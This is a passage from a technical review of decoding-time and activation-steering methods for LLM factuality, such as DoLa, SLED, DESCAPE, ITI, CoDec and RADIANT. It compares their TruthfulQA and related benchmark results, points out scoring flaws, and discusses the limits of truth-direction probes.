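In the first case, the contrast corrects the error. In the second, both tokens have the same low probability in the early layer, so dividing by the early probabilities leaves their ratio unchanged and the wrong token still wins. In general, DoLa corrects an error only if the early layer favors the wrong token by a larger ratio than the final layer does. Here the final layer favors it by 5 to 4, so the early layer has to favor it by more than that.

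DoLa's formula has no term for whether a token is correct. If the labels in the first case were swapped, DoLa would turn a right answer into a wrong one. Whether it helps overall depends on how often early layers favor the wrong token rather than the right one, which has to be tested.

The filter is there because ratios of tiny numbers can be huge. Without it, a nonsensical token with a final probability of 0.001 and an early one of 0.00001 would have a ratio of 100 and score higher than both tokens in either case. But the filter also limits what DoLa can correct. If the top token has a final probability above about 0.91, the others share less than 0.09, so none of them can reach a tenth of it. Only the top token then passes the filter, and DoLa cannot change the output.

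In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five defenses that need no retraining, including DoLa, on confident errors (wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95). The defenses removed at most 5% to 8% of these errors while keeping at least 97% of the correct answers. For DoLa with the standard filter, we would expect a similar result from the arithmetic alone.

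### The original results

Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on four sizes of LLaMA, the first generation of Meta's open models. Their main test was TruthfulQA, in both its multiple-choice and free-answer versions. The multiple-choice scores are MC1, the share of questions on which the best true answer gets the highest probability, and MC2, the share of the total probability that falls on true answers. They used a fine-tuned GPT-3 to rate the free answers for truth and informativeness.

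The table gives percentages for ordinary decoding and then for DoLa. The column for false answers is 100 minus the paper's truthfulness score.

| Model | MC2 | Truthful and informative | False answers | "I have no comment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 40.6 → 63.8 | 26.9 → 40.8 | 69.6 → 57.9 | 2.9 → 0.6 |
| LLaMA-13B | 43.3 → 64.9 | 32.4 → 44.6 | 61.2 → 51.2 | 6.7 → 2.1 |
| LLaMA-33B | 49.5 → 62.3 | 31.7 → 49.1 | 37.5 → 43.6 | 38.1 → 8.2 |
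| LLaMA-65B | 46.9 → 64.6 | 34.8 → 49.2 | 49.8 → 45.7 | 19.1 → 4.8 |

The paper's headline result is that DoLa raised the share of answers that were both truthful and informative by 12 to 17 points. Part of this gain comes from models answering more often. The 33B model gained the most, but it also gave more false answers with DoLa than without, because it declined fewer questions. The two smallest models rarely declined even without DoLa, and DoLa reduced their false answers by 10 to 12 points.

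MC1 improved less than MC2. It rose from 25.6 to 32.2 on the 7B model but changed by about a point or less on the other three.

DoLa corrected some individual answers. When asked when the Declaration of Independence was officially signed, LLaMA-33B answered July 4, 1776, but with DoLa it gave the correct date, August 2. However, the model originally declined to describe the effects of red shoes, and with DoLa it wrote that they make it harder to hide.

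DoLa also raised scores by about 1 to 4 points on FACTOR, a test in which a model picks the one accurate continuation of a passage out of four. It slowed generation by only 1% to 8%. But on GPT-2 Medium, a much smaller model, DoLa lowered accuracy on the news part of FACTOR from 41% to 22%. The researchers conjecture that small models have too little factual knowledge for their layers to differ usefully. They also acknowledge that DoLa can't correct misinformation a model learned in training.

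One result in the appendix does not fit the hypothesis well. DoLa still reached an MC2 of 61.7 on LLaMA-7B when it always used layer 0, the word embeddings, as the early layer. That is almost as high as with the careful choice of layer. If the method worked by contrasting a plausible wrong answer with a factual one, layer 0 should be a poor substitute, because it has not processed anything.

### The missing softmax

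The likely explanation is a scoring detail that Chuang and colleagues disclosed in the same appendix. For the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA only, they left out the last softmax and added up the raw scores $F$ over the tokens of each answer. They had found that this raised LLaMA-7B's score from 52.2 to 63.8.

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, showed why leaving it out is a mistake. An answer's usual score is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, which are never above zero, so an extra token cannot raise the total. A log ratio can be above zero, and then each extra token does raise the total. An answer of ten tokens that score 1.0 each gets 10 points, while an answer of four tokens that score 1.5 each gets only 6. On several TruthfulQA questions the true answer is also the longest, so a program that rewards length picks it because it is long.

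They confirmed this with a control that used a model's ordinary final logits, with no contrast between layers. They shifted the logits so that all were positive, added 20 to each, and scored the answers without a softmax. The table shows MC2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Ordinary scoring | DoLa | DoLa without softmax | No contrast, logits raised by 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
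| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

On every model in the table, raising the logits did about as well as the reported version of DoLa or better. On LLaMA-7B, DoLa's reported score was 0.64, against a baseline of 0.41. Corrected scoring lowered it to 0.52, which is still well above the baseline but removes roughly half of the original gain. Da Silva and colleagues obtained the corrected figure with the plausibility filter switched off ($\alpha = 0$), and their score at the standard setting of $\alpha = 0.1$ was 0.44. Turning the filter off does no harm when scoring fixed answers, but a model needs the filter when it writes freely. Much stricter filters, with $\alpha$ at 0.75 or 0.9, raised MC2 to about 0.55 but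 pushed MC1 slightly below the baseline.

The inflated scores seem to have spread to later papers. *LayerCake* (2025), which proposes a rival method, lists DoLa on Llama 3 8B with scores of 34.2 for MC1, 64.6 for MC2 and 32.9 for a third score, MC3. Da Silva and colleagues got similar scores without the softmax (33, 63 and 32) and lower ones with it (32, 49 and 24), so *LayerCake* probably used the original scoring.

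### Ten models instead of one family

Da Silva and colleagues ran DoLa on ten models from seven families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They tried four sets of candidate layers and six values of $\alpha$ and reported the best result for each model, which favors DoLa. Even so, only LLaMA 7B and Pythia improved substantially on TruthfulQA. Llama 3 and Mistral showed no gain, and Llama 2 70B lost three points on MC1.

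The Qwen 2 models got worse on MC2, with the larger one falling from 0.63 to 0.46 and the smaller one from 0.58 to 0.51. An appendix table lists the smaller model's baseline as 0.49, which would make its result a gain, but this is probably a copying error because the same number appears as a DoLa result elsewhere in the appendix.

The results on FACTOR were similar. LLaMA 7B's score rose from 58% to 63%, Pythia's fell from 51% to 48%, and the other eight models' scores changed by one percentage point or less.

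The re-test covers only multiple choice, because the GPT-3 judge for free answers was no longer available. Softmax keeps the tokens in the same order, so leaving it out does not affect free answers, and the original free-answer results on LLaMA remain valid. Two later papers that used DoLa as a baseline suggest that these results mostly don't carry over to newer models.

*DeLTa* (He, Takase and colleagues, 2025) found that DoLa raised the share of truthful and informative answers on Llama-3.1-8B from 44% to 48%. On Mistral-7B it cut the share from 54% to 43%, and on Qwen2.5-7B from 64% to 63% or 55%, depending on which half of the layers it used. *Look Before You Leap* (Ryu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested the chat-tuned versions of similar models and found losses on Llama and Qwen and a gain of about one point on Mistral. The two papers disagree about both Llama and Mistral, which suggests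 that any effect is fragile.

DoLa also makes a model look more certain. In *Decoding Uncertainty*, Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025) found that it cut the average entropy of a Llama 3 chat model's token predictions on TriviaQA from 0.80 to 0.41. Yet the probability of an answer became a slightly worse guide to its quality on all three models they tested. Anyone who uses token probabilities to flag possible errors would have to reset the threshold after switching DoLa on.

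### Right and wrong tokens rise together

To explain the failures, Da Silva and colleagues projected every layer of each model and tracked the probabilities of the right and wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions. Both stayed low through most of the network and then began to climb at the same layer. This is the second case in the worked example, where both early probabilities are 0.01, so the contrast corrects nothing.

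Huang and colleagues found something similar with a different test. In Mistral-7B, the gap between the chosen token's logit and those of competing tokens stayed near zero through the early and middle layers and grew only in the last 15% of the network. It grew in much the same way for confident errors as for confident correct answers. Chuang and colleagues thus seem to have been right that facts emerge in the late layers, but errors emerge there too.

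The contrast can still help despite a shared starting point. If the early probabilities were 0.010 for the wrong token and 0.005 for the right one, the ratios would be 50 and 80, and the right token would score higher. If the two early values were reversed, the ratios would be 100 and 40, and DoLa would make the error worse. The outcome depends on tiny differences between projected probabilities, which is where the logit lens is least trustworthy. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* points out that layers may represent the same feature differently, so the final matrix can decode an early layer incorrectly even when the output looks sensible.

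DoLa's rule for picking a layer may add to the problem. It selects the layer that differs most from the final one, which is often the least developed layer. *PruneCD* (2025) reports that DoLa frequently chooses the earliest layer available and that the resulting contrast has little influence on the output. *PruneCD* instead gets the weaker prediction by skipping eight middle layers and running the rest of the network, so the prediction still passes through the last layers. Other methods, such as the one in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026), keep DoLa's formula and change how the layer is chosen.

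Nobody has explained why LLaMA 7B and Pythia are exceptions. Da Silva and colleagues considered whether the two-stage training that many newer models go through might explain the difference. But in saved copies of OLMo from different points in its training, they found the late, simultaneous rise already present after 100 billion tokens, well before the second stage. They also compared the models' architectures and found no pattern. The amount and quality of training data remain possible causes.

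### Using more layers: SLED and DeLTa

If the weakness lies in relying on one early layer, an obvious remedy is to use many. *SLED* (2024), a method developed with Google Research, compares the final logits with those of all the earlier layers and combines the results into an estimate, $p$, of what the model "really" has stored. It then moves the final logits $s$ a limited distance toward that estimate. At temperature 1 the step works out as

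$$s^{*}(x) = s(x) - \eta\,\big(q_N(x) - p(x)\big),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Take the same final probabilities as before, 0.5 for the wrong token and 0.4 for the right one, and suppose the estimate is 0.3 and 0.6. With $\eta = 2$, the wrong token's logit falls by 0.4 and the right one's rises by 0.4. The right token ends up with 64% of the two-token total.

Google's examples for SLED imply that earlier layers can be right when the final layer is wrong, which differs from DoLa's picture of the layers. *Making LLMs more accurate by using all of their layers* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) describes a word problem about six toys at 10 tokens each with a 10% discount. After "6 x 10", the final layer favors "=", which omits the discount, while many of the middle layers favor "x", which leads to the right answer. DoLa would push the output away from whatever an earlier layer favored,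 so it could make this error worse. Both patterns presumably occur, and neither method can detect which one is present.

Rashtchian and Juan report that SLED improved accuracy over both the original models and DoLa by up to 16% on two difficult datasets, and took about 4% longer than DoLa. Google tested it well beyond the LLaMA family, on models including Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and Mistral. Results from outside Google are more mixed. The table below is from Ryu and colleagues, who developed DESCAPE. The first three columns of numbers give the percentage of TruthfulQA answers that were both truthful and informative, and the last three give FActScore, also in percent.

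| Decoding | Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | Mistral-7B, TruthfulQA | Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | Llama-3.1-8B, FActScore | Mistral-7B, FActScore | Qwen2.5-7B, FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 44.4 | 41.6 | 39.7 | 47.1 | 47.0 | 40.7 |
| DoLa | 39.3 | 43.0 | 34.3 | 47.3 | 45.6 | 28.6 |
| SLED | 42.5 | 43.3 | 41.7 | 49.3 | 45.0 | 39.1 |
| DESCAPE | 48.5 | 43.4 | 42.2 | 67.2 | 47.9 | 40.8 |

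SLED beat greedy decoding in three of the six columns and lost in the other three, never by more than about two points. Comparisons like this depend a good deal on the code. *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (2025) describes reworking SLED for newer models with help from SLED's original team. Hashimoto and colleagues found that SLED's answer probabilities were useless for spotting errors on a Llama 2 chat model. But their average negative log probability was about −1,700, and a negative log probability can't be below zero, so another missing softmax may be the cause.

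SLED partly addresses the re-test's findings. Unlike DoLa, it doesn't depend on one layer, and it helps some newer models. But if right and wrong tokens have equally low probabilities until the last few layers, averaging over more layers adds no information about which is right.

DeLTa, a method from He and colleagues, doesn't use the early layers. It fits a straight line through a token's logits in the last few layers and takes the line's value at a "virtual" layer, at or just beyond the last one. If a token's logit is 10, 12 and 14 in layers 30 to 32, the line gives 15 for layer 32.5. DeLTa then applies DoLa's plausibility filter and turns the new logits into probabilities.

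The DeLTa paper reports a rise on TriviaQA from 39.1% to 44.1% for Qwen2.5-7B and similar gains for two other models. It also tests the filter alone, which did at least as well. The filter matched DeLTa on Qwen (44.1%) and Llama-3.1-8B (53.8%), and scored 54.5% on Mistral-7B, compared with 54.1% for DeLTa.

Some of these ties are exact for a mathematical reason. On TriviaQA, tuning for Qwen and Llama selected a line through only the last two layers, read at the last one. A line through two points passes through both, so this returns the model's ordinary logits, and DeLTa only applies its filter. Five of the paper's fifteen combinations of model and task use this setting, and only two extend the line past the final layer.

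The filter helped because the baseline sampled at a temperature of 0.9, which sometimes draws unlikely tokens. It would not change the output of greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. The baseline also lacked the repetition penalty that the other methods used. On TruthfulQA, DeLTa raised the share of truthful and informative answers on Llama and Qwen but lowered it on Mistral, from 53.8% to 47.0%. The line seems to help on reasoning questions, where DeLTa beat the filter by about 3 to 6 points on one test. However, DeLTa's results on factual errors do not refute the re-test, and the method made generation 1.4 to 5 times slower.

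### Switching layers off: DESCAPE

DESCAPE, which Ryu and colleagues published in September 2026, does without the logit lens. Instead of asking what an early layer would predict, it measures how much a token depends on a particular group of layers. Each layer contains a feed-forward block (MLP), which earlier research has linked to factual recall. Ryu and colleagues set the output of these blocks to zero in a group of neighboring layers and recorded how far the probability of a token fell:

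$$\delta(x) = \log p(x) - \log p_{\text{off}}(x).$$

They tried different groups of layers and kept the one with the largest effect on correct answers. This was layers 12–18 in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and layers 20–26 in Mistral-7B. The signal $\delta$ was high for names and numbers and near zero for words such as "the". It was also abnormally high more often for hallucinated tokens than for accurate ones.

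Like DoLa's score, this quantity is a log ratio between the full model and a weakened one. In DoLa, a larger ratio is always better, but DESCAPE adds 0.3 to a token's log probability when $\delta$ is between 0.5 and 3, and subtracts half of the excess over 3 when $\delta$ is higher. Suppose the wrong token from the worked example has a $\delta$ of 5 and the right one a $\delta$ of 2. The wrong token's weight falls from 0.5 to about 0.18, and the right one's rises from 0.4 to 0.54. DESCAPE also uses beam search, which keeps the five best partial answers at each step, so an early choice can still lose to a better continuation.

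Running the model twice for every token would be slow, so a small probe estimates $\delta$ from one hidden state and the candidate token. The probe learns from measured values of $\delta$, without true or false labels. Generation with the probe takes 1.10 times as long as greedy decoding, but this depends on stopping the search early. In a pilot on Llama, removing early stopping doubled the time per token.

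DESCAPE addresses the re-test's findings better than SLED or DeLTa does. It doesn't depend on right and wrong tokens separating in the early layers. Ryu and colleagues tested it on three families of models where layer contrast tends to fail, and it had the best TruthfulQA score on all three. But the gains over greedy decoding were only 2 to 4 points. On Llama, the gain came entirely from more informative answers, and the share of truthful answers fell from 62.9% to 62.0%.

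The jump in FActScore on Llama, from 47 to 67, is much larger than any other gain in the paper, and the other two models gained less than a point. In a pilot on 100 samples, the same search scored 57.8 with both the bonus and the penalty switched off and 61.6 with them on, so the signal may account for only a small part of the 20 points. Knowing the number of claims per biography would also help interpret the jump.

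It is also unclear how much the benefit depends on $\delta$ measuring what it is supposed to. When Ryu and colleagues replaced the probe's estimates with the true values, TruthfulQA scores fell slightly on all three models, from 48.5 to 46.7 on Llama. They designed the method mainly for errors where the model has the relevant knowledge but decoding fails to bring it out. DESCAPE does not separate these from errors where the model lacks the knowledge, and choosing among the candidates is unlikely to produce the right answer when the knowledge is missing.

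## Shifting internal activations toward truthful answers: Inference-Time Intervention

DESCAPE uses a hidden state to decide which token to favor, without changing it. *Inference-Time Intervention*, or ITI (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023), changes the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes inside its layers. ITI uses probes to find directions that separate true answers from false ones, then shifts the activations in the "true" direction at every token. Unlike DoLa, it needs labeled examples, but only a few.

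### How ITI changes the activations

ITI works on attention heads, which are small units inside a layer that gather information from earlier tokens, giving more weight to some than to others, and add the result to the current hidden state. LLaMA-7B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, 1,024 in all, and each head produces a vector of 128 numbers.

1. Li and colleagues joined TruthfulQA questions to the true and false answers that come with them, ran the model on each pair, and recorded the output of every head at the last token.
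2. They trained one probe per head to separate true answers from false ones and kept the $K$ heads whose probes did best on held-out examples.
3. In each of these heads they computed a direction $\theta$. The version that worked best runs from the average activation for false answers to the average for true ones.
4. While the model writes, the program adds a step along $\theta$ to the output of each chosen head, at every token.

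If $x_\ell$ is the hidden state entering layer $\ell$, the attention part of the layer becomes

$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + \sum_{h} Q_\ell^h\Big(\text{Att}_\ell^h(P_\ell^h x_\ell) + \alpha\,\sigma_\ell^h\,\theta_\ell^h\Big).$$

The matrix $P$ shrinks the hidden state to the head's 128 numbers, Att mixes in information from earlier tokens, and $Q$ maps the result back to full size. The last term is the intervention, which contains the direction $\theta$, the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the head's activations along that direction, and the strength $\alpha$. It is zero for heads outside the chosen set.

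For LLaMA-7B, Li and colleagues used 48 heads and a strength of 15, which shifts each chosen head's activation by 15 standard deviations. This is a large shift for one head, but the intervention directly changes fewer than 5% of the heads.

Increasing the intervention strength $\alpha$ makes answers more truthful but less informative. A small $\alpha$ changes little, while a large one makes the model evasive or disrupts its language, so the combined score for truthfulness and informativeness rises and then falls as $\alpha$ grows.

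The push is also the same for every question. Because it contains no information about the Nobel Prize or the capital of Washington State, it can only make the model favor one kind of answer over another, not supply a missing fact.

### The original results

The best-known result is for Alpaca, a LLaMA model fine-tuned to follow instructions. ITI raised its TruthfulQA score from 32.5% to 65.1%. This score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, although the paper's abstract calls it truthfulness. Truthfulness alone rose from 32.7% to 66.6%. About 98% of the answers were therefore still informative, so Alpaca did not improve by declining to answer. Shifting activations in random directions made little difference, which shows that the direction mattered.

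Li and colleagues report that the method found useful heads and directions with as few as 40 examples, and they tuned its settings on 81 questions.

A probe on the best single attention head classified 83.3% of held-out answers correctly. "Inference-Time Intervention" reports a gap of 40 percentage points between probe accuracy and the accuracy of the model's own answers, and suggests that a model may represent how likely something is to be true even while it states a falsehood.

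However, the two tasks differ in difficulty. The probe classifies human-written answers as true or false, and guessing would get roughly half of them right. The model has to write its own answers to questions chosen because they invite misconceptions. Some gap in accuracy would therefore exist even if the model had no hidden knowledge.

### Choosing tokens by confidence: CoDec

Liu, Fatahi Bayat and Wang (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Factuality via Activation-Based Confidence Calibration and Guided Decoding*, argue that changing activations can interfere with a model's reasoning. Their method, CoDec, reads the hidden states without changing them.

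It relies on a classifier that averages the last layer's hidden states over an answer and returns a confidence between 0 and 1. The standard version trains on four sampled answers per question, each graded right or wrong. Training directly on these grades tends to make a classifier overconfident or underconfident, so Liu, Fatahi Bayat and Wang first train trial classifiers and sort the answers into ten bins by the confidence those classifiers assign. Each answer's training target is then the share of right answers in its bin. If 60% of the answers with a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8 are right, each gets a target of 0.6.

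On Llama2-7b, the average gap between the classifier's confidence and the accuracy was 0.054 across five question sets, compared with 0.125 for a measure of agreement among ten samples.

CoDec then writes an answer as follows.

1. It takes the seven most probable next tokens.
2. It feeds each one to the model and computes a confidence $c$ from the resulting hidden state.
3. It picks the token with the highest score, $s = 0.3\,p + 0.7\,c$, where $p$ is the token's ordinary probability.
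4. Once the answer is complete, it compares the confidence of the whole answer with that of the greedy answer and keeps its own only if the confidence is higher.

In the paper's example, the question is where the Pilgrims first landed. The right answer is Provincetown, but Plymouth is the popular answer. Suppose the model gives "Plymouth" a probability of 0.5 and "Provincetown" 0.3, and the classifier gives them confidences of 0.4 and 0.7. The scores are then 0.43 and 0.58, so CoDec outputs "Provincetown".

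CoDec can also reject a token whose probability is near 1, which DoLa's filter prevents. Even when one token has a probability of 0.98 and another 0.01, CoDec chooses the second if its confidence is more than 0.42 higher. CoDec's extra passes through the model reduced speed by 15% on Llama2-7b, compared with 1% for ITI.

### ITI and CoDec on the same models

Liu, Fatahi Bayat and Wang compared the two methods on TruthfulQA and trained both on the human-written answers that Li and colleagues used. The table gives percentages.

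| Model | Truthful, greedy | Truthful, ITI | Truthful, CoDec | Informative, greedy | Informative, ITI | Informative, CoDec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | 42.4 | 37.5 | 77.2 | 91.4 | 92.7 | 72.6 |
| Llama2-13b | 34.8 | 44.9 | 67.7 | 94.6 | 92.9 | 83.8 |
| Llama3-8b | 58.6 | 34.6 | 83.8 | 81.4 | 93.4 | 71.1 |

ITI helped only the 13b model. On Llama3-8b, it cut truthfulness by 24 points. Up to half of that drop could come from fewer refusals, which count as truthful, but the rest must come from new false statements.

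CoDec did much better than ITI, raising Llama3-8b's truthfulness from 58.6% to 83.8%, but part of that gain came from declining to answer more often. If every uninformative answer was a truthful refusal, the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose by less, from 40% to 55%, which is still a large gain. With ITI, that share fell to 28%.

The results also depend on the training answers and the prompt. Another comparison used a different prompt and took the wrong training answers from the models' own samples. In that comparison, ITI raised Llama3-8b's truthfulness from 28.6% to 32.1%, and CoDec raised it to 42.4%. ITI also lowered the same model's accuracy on TriviaQA from 73.7% to 61.3%. CoDec stayed within one percentage point of greedy decoding on TriviaQA and on the three other ordinary question sets.

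CoDec therefore seems to help mainly with popular misconceptions. When asked which subjects Einstein flunked in school, a model answered math and physics without CoDec, but with it said there was no evidence that he had flunked any. On a question about which group has about 6,200 known species, CoDec only changed the wrong answer from mammals to birds. Liu, Fatahi Bayat and Wang suspect that the model lacked this fact, in which case choosing differently among its candidates would not help. They did not test CoDec on answers of a paragraph or more.

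Results for ITI on other models are just as uneven. In *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Sun (2026) tested a reimplementation of ITI on 100 questions, and its best result was 2 points below greedy decoding. But *REAL* (2025), which follows ITI except in how it selects the heads, reports that truthfulness on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 57% to 81% and that answers became more informative. The choice of heads may explain some of ITI's failures.

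### Carrying the directions over to long answers: RADIANT

ITI shifts the activations of attention heads in many layers. A shift in an early layer changes the input to every later one, so the later heads' activations no longer resemble those on which Li and colleagues trained their probes. RADIANT, a method introduced in *Distributional Surgery for Language Model Activations* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), is designed to avoid this by working in a single layer. A probe on each head in that layer classifies the text as truthful or untruthful. If enough probes classify it as untruthful, RADIANT edits the activations of the heads that those probes read.

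Nguyen and colleagues replace a head's activation $a$ with $Ga + g$, so the size of the change depends on $a$, whereas ITI's step is constant. They choose $G$ and $g$ to move the activations as little as possible while bringing most of them to the side that the probe classifies as truthful.

On LLaMA-7B, RADIANT raised the share of truthful TruthfulQA answers from 22% to 44%, compared with 28% for ITI. It was probably less selective than its design suggests, because at the chosen setting the probes missed almost no false answers but also flagged 78% of the true ones on average. A stronger edit did not improve truthfulness further and lowered informativeness from 91% to 84%, the same trade-off as with ITI.

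Nguyen and colleagues also tested the directions learned from TruthfulQA on long answers, without further training. They used 120 LongFact samples, and GPT-4 judged each claim. The table gives the results as percentages.

| Model | Measure | Unmodified | ITI | RADIANT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Precision | 87.5 | 88.0 | 88.5 |
| | Recall at 128 | 55.4 | 56.7 | 56.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Precision | 88.2 | 87.8 | 89.0 |
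| | Recall at 128 | 59.2 | 58.7 | 59.2 |

RADIANT improved precision by about one point. Each answer contains roughly 80 claims, about 10 of them false, so RADIANT removed about one false claim per answer. ITI helped Qwen slightly and hurt Mistral slightly. With 120 samples and no error bars, differences this small could be due to chance.

The paper also reports F1 scores, which show a slightly larger lead for RADIANT, but five of the six are higher than is possible given the reported precision and recall. An average of F1 scores can't exceed the F1 computed from average precision and average recall. For unmodified Qwen, that limit is 67.9, but the paper reports 69.0.

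The directions might do little on LongFact because they have little effect on these two models in general. On TruthfulQA, ITI lowered Mistral's truthfulness from 80% to 77%. It raised Qwen's from 64% to 74%, but the product of truthfulness and informativeness stayed at about 50%, so the answers became less informative. (The paper's column headings for these results appear to be swapped, because the product cannot exceed the truthful share.) RADIANT raised truthfulness by 2 points on Mistral and 13 on Qwen, but it raised Qwen's precision on long answers by only one point.

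Transfer to other short questions looks a little better. Li and colleagues found small gains on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Nguyen and colleagues found that RADIANT raised LLaMA-7B's truthfulness on a version of Natural Questions from 18.5% to 22.1%, while ITI added less than half a point. They also report gains for both methods on TriviaQA, but their 92% baseline is hard to believe, because the newer Llama2-7b got only 69% of TriviaQA right in the CoDec experiments. The judge probably accepted many wrong answers.

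### Truth, or the style of the training set

A probe learns whatever separates its true examples from its false ones. In TruthfulQA, the false answer often repeats a familiar claim, such as that Einstein got bad grades in school, and the true answer denies it. A probe could therefore score well by recognizing denials. If so, shifting activations along its direction would make a model deny familiar claims more often without helping it recall facts such as birthplaces. Training methods that use a probe's score as a reward could have the same problem.

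Good evidence supports this worry. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained a probe on TruthfulQA alone. It classified 82% of new TruthfulQA examples correctly but averaged 54% on eight other datasets, where guessing gets 50%. Asking the model whether the answers were correct worked better, at 63%. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025), the directions for different tasks were nearly at right angles, and probes transferred poorly between tasks.

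Probes on early layers seem especially misleading. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on sentences containing "not". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was close to 0, so the probes systematically marked true sentences as false. They had learned a feature tied to whether a sentence was affirmative or negative. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both affirmative and negative sentences, but it still failed when the model had to count how many of five cities were in a given country. Putting a question such as "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact rotated the truth direction by almost 90 degrees.

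Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* that true and false statements became harder for probes to separate as the text grew less like ordinary writing. This happened on every dataset they tried, including TruthfulQA. They added typos, rearranged the word order or translated the statements, and trained a new probe on each altered version. This ruled out the explanation that the model represents truth well and the probe merely fails to transfer.

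The direction does come from what the model has learned. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on statements about animals. The probes got a perfect AUROC of 1.0 with Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.50 to 0.58 after the model's weights were replaced with random numbers. This does not show that the direction represents truth, because a trained model also represents style. The stronger evidence is that accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of task rose to about 70% when Liu, Chen and colleagues trained on a varied collection of more than 40 datasets. About ten examples per dataset were enough for high performance.

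*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the two views. It argues that a model has some truth directions that work across many subjects and others that work in only one, and that a probe trained on one subject picks up a mixture of both kinds. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on facts mostly failed to detect cases where the model changed its answer to agree with a user, but a probe trained on all the paper's datasets together worked on all of them. The paper also shows that the plain angle between two directions is a poor guide to transfer, since most of the thousands of dimensions barely vary. A measure that gives more weight to the dimensions that vary predicted transfer almost perfectly. This weakens the argument based on right angles between directions, but not the evidence that probes trained on one dataset transfer badly.

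A direction that detects errors well may still be a poor choice for shifting activations. Ying and colleagues tested this on Llama-8B with 1,024 factual questions, each paired with a right and a wrong answer. Shifting activations along subject-specific directions raised the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by about 5% on average, while using the general direction lowered them by about 7%. The effect was largest where the model already strongly preferred the right answer, and close to zero where it preferred the wrong one.

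Their intervention used only one direction in one layer, so it was probably much weaker than ITI's, and a stronger one might change more answers. At the strength they tested, even the subject-specific directions that helped mostly reinforced correct answers the model already preferred and did little to correct its errors.

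## A 2026 controlled test of decoding methods on instruction-tuned models

The original DoLa results came from base models, which have only learned to continue text, and ITI's best-known result came from Alpaca, a lightly tuned model. Most people now use instruction-tuned models, which are trained further on requests paired with good responses and often then on human preferences. These models score much higher even without DoLa or ITI. With greedy decoding, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answers about 61% of TruthfulQA questions truthfully and informatively, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answers 76% that way. Alpaca scored 32.5% before ITI, though with a different judge. A method that mainly corrects common misconceptions therefore has less to correct in the newer models.

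Sun tested whether decoding methods still help on instruction-tuned models. The study covers fifteen methods and five models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, four of them instruction-tuned. The benchmarks are TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and HaluEval QA, another set of knowledge questions. Sun did not test every method on every model, and most of the detailed results are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

Besides DoLa and ITI, the methods include contrastive decoding, which subtracts a weaker model's logits from the main model's. TRACE-LD is a small trained adapter that reads the hidden states and adjusts the logits while the model's weights stay fixed. Two other methods change the prompt instead of the decoding. Chain-of-thought prompting has the model reason before it answers, and self-critique has it review and revise its first answer.

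### Six controls against false gains

| Control | What Sun did | False gain it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Separate training data | Trained the learned methods on 512 HaluEval examples, with no TruthfulQA questions | The method has already seen the test questions |
| Several judges | Varied the LLM judge and its instructions | One judge happens to favor the method's answers |
| Simple baselines | Tried other temperatures, and sampling from only the most probable tokens | An elaborate method only matches a free change of settings |
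| Length and refusals | Compared answers of similar length, and left out refusals | Longer or less cautious answers pass for more accurate ones |
| Bootstrap intervals | Resampled the questions 10,000 times | The method got lucky with the choice of questions |
| Repeated runs | Ran the evaluation with three random seeds | The gain is no larger than the variation between runs |

A paired bootstrap interval shows how much a result depends on which questions were in the test. A program draws 817 questions at random, with replacement, from the 817 in TruthfulQA, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then computes the difference between the two methods' scores, using the same drawn questions for both. After 10,000 draws, the interval covers the middle 95% of the differences. If it includes zero, the test has not shown that either method is better.

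Self-critique improved the mark on 68 of the 817 questions, worsened it on 43, and left it unchanged on the rest. The net gain is 25 questions, or 3.1 percentage points, with an interval from 0.5 to 5.6.

### Results on Llama-3-8B-Instruct

The table gives the percentage of TruthfulQA answers that the original judge, Llama-3.3-70B, marked as both truthful and informative. Each row compares a method with greedy decoding on the same questions.

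| Method | Questions | Greedy | With the method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.3 | 100 | 59.0 | 61.0 | +2.0 |
| Temperature 0.3 | 817 | 61.1 | 62.1 | +1.0 |
| DoLa, best of 7 settings | 200 | 61.0 | 60.0 | −1.0 |
| ITI, best of 4 settings | 100 | 58.0 | 56.0 | −2.0 |
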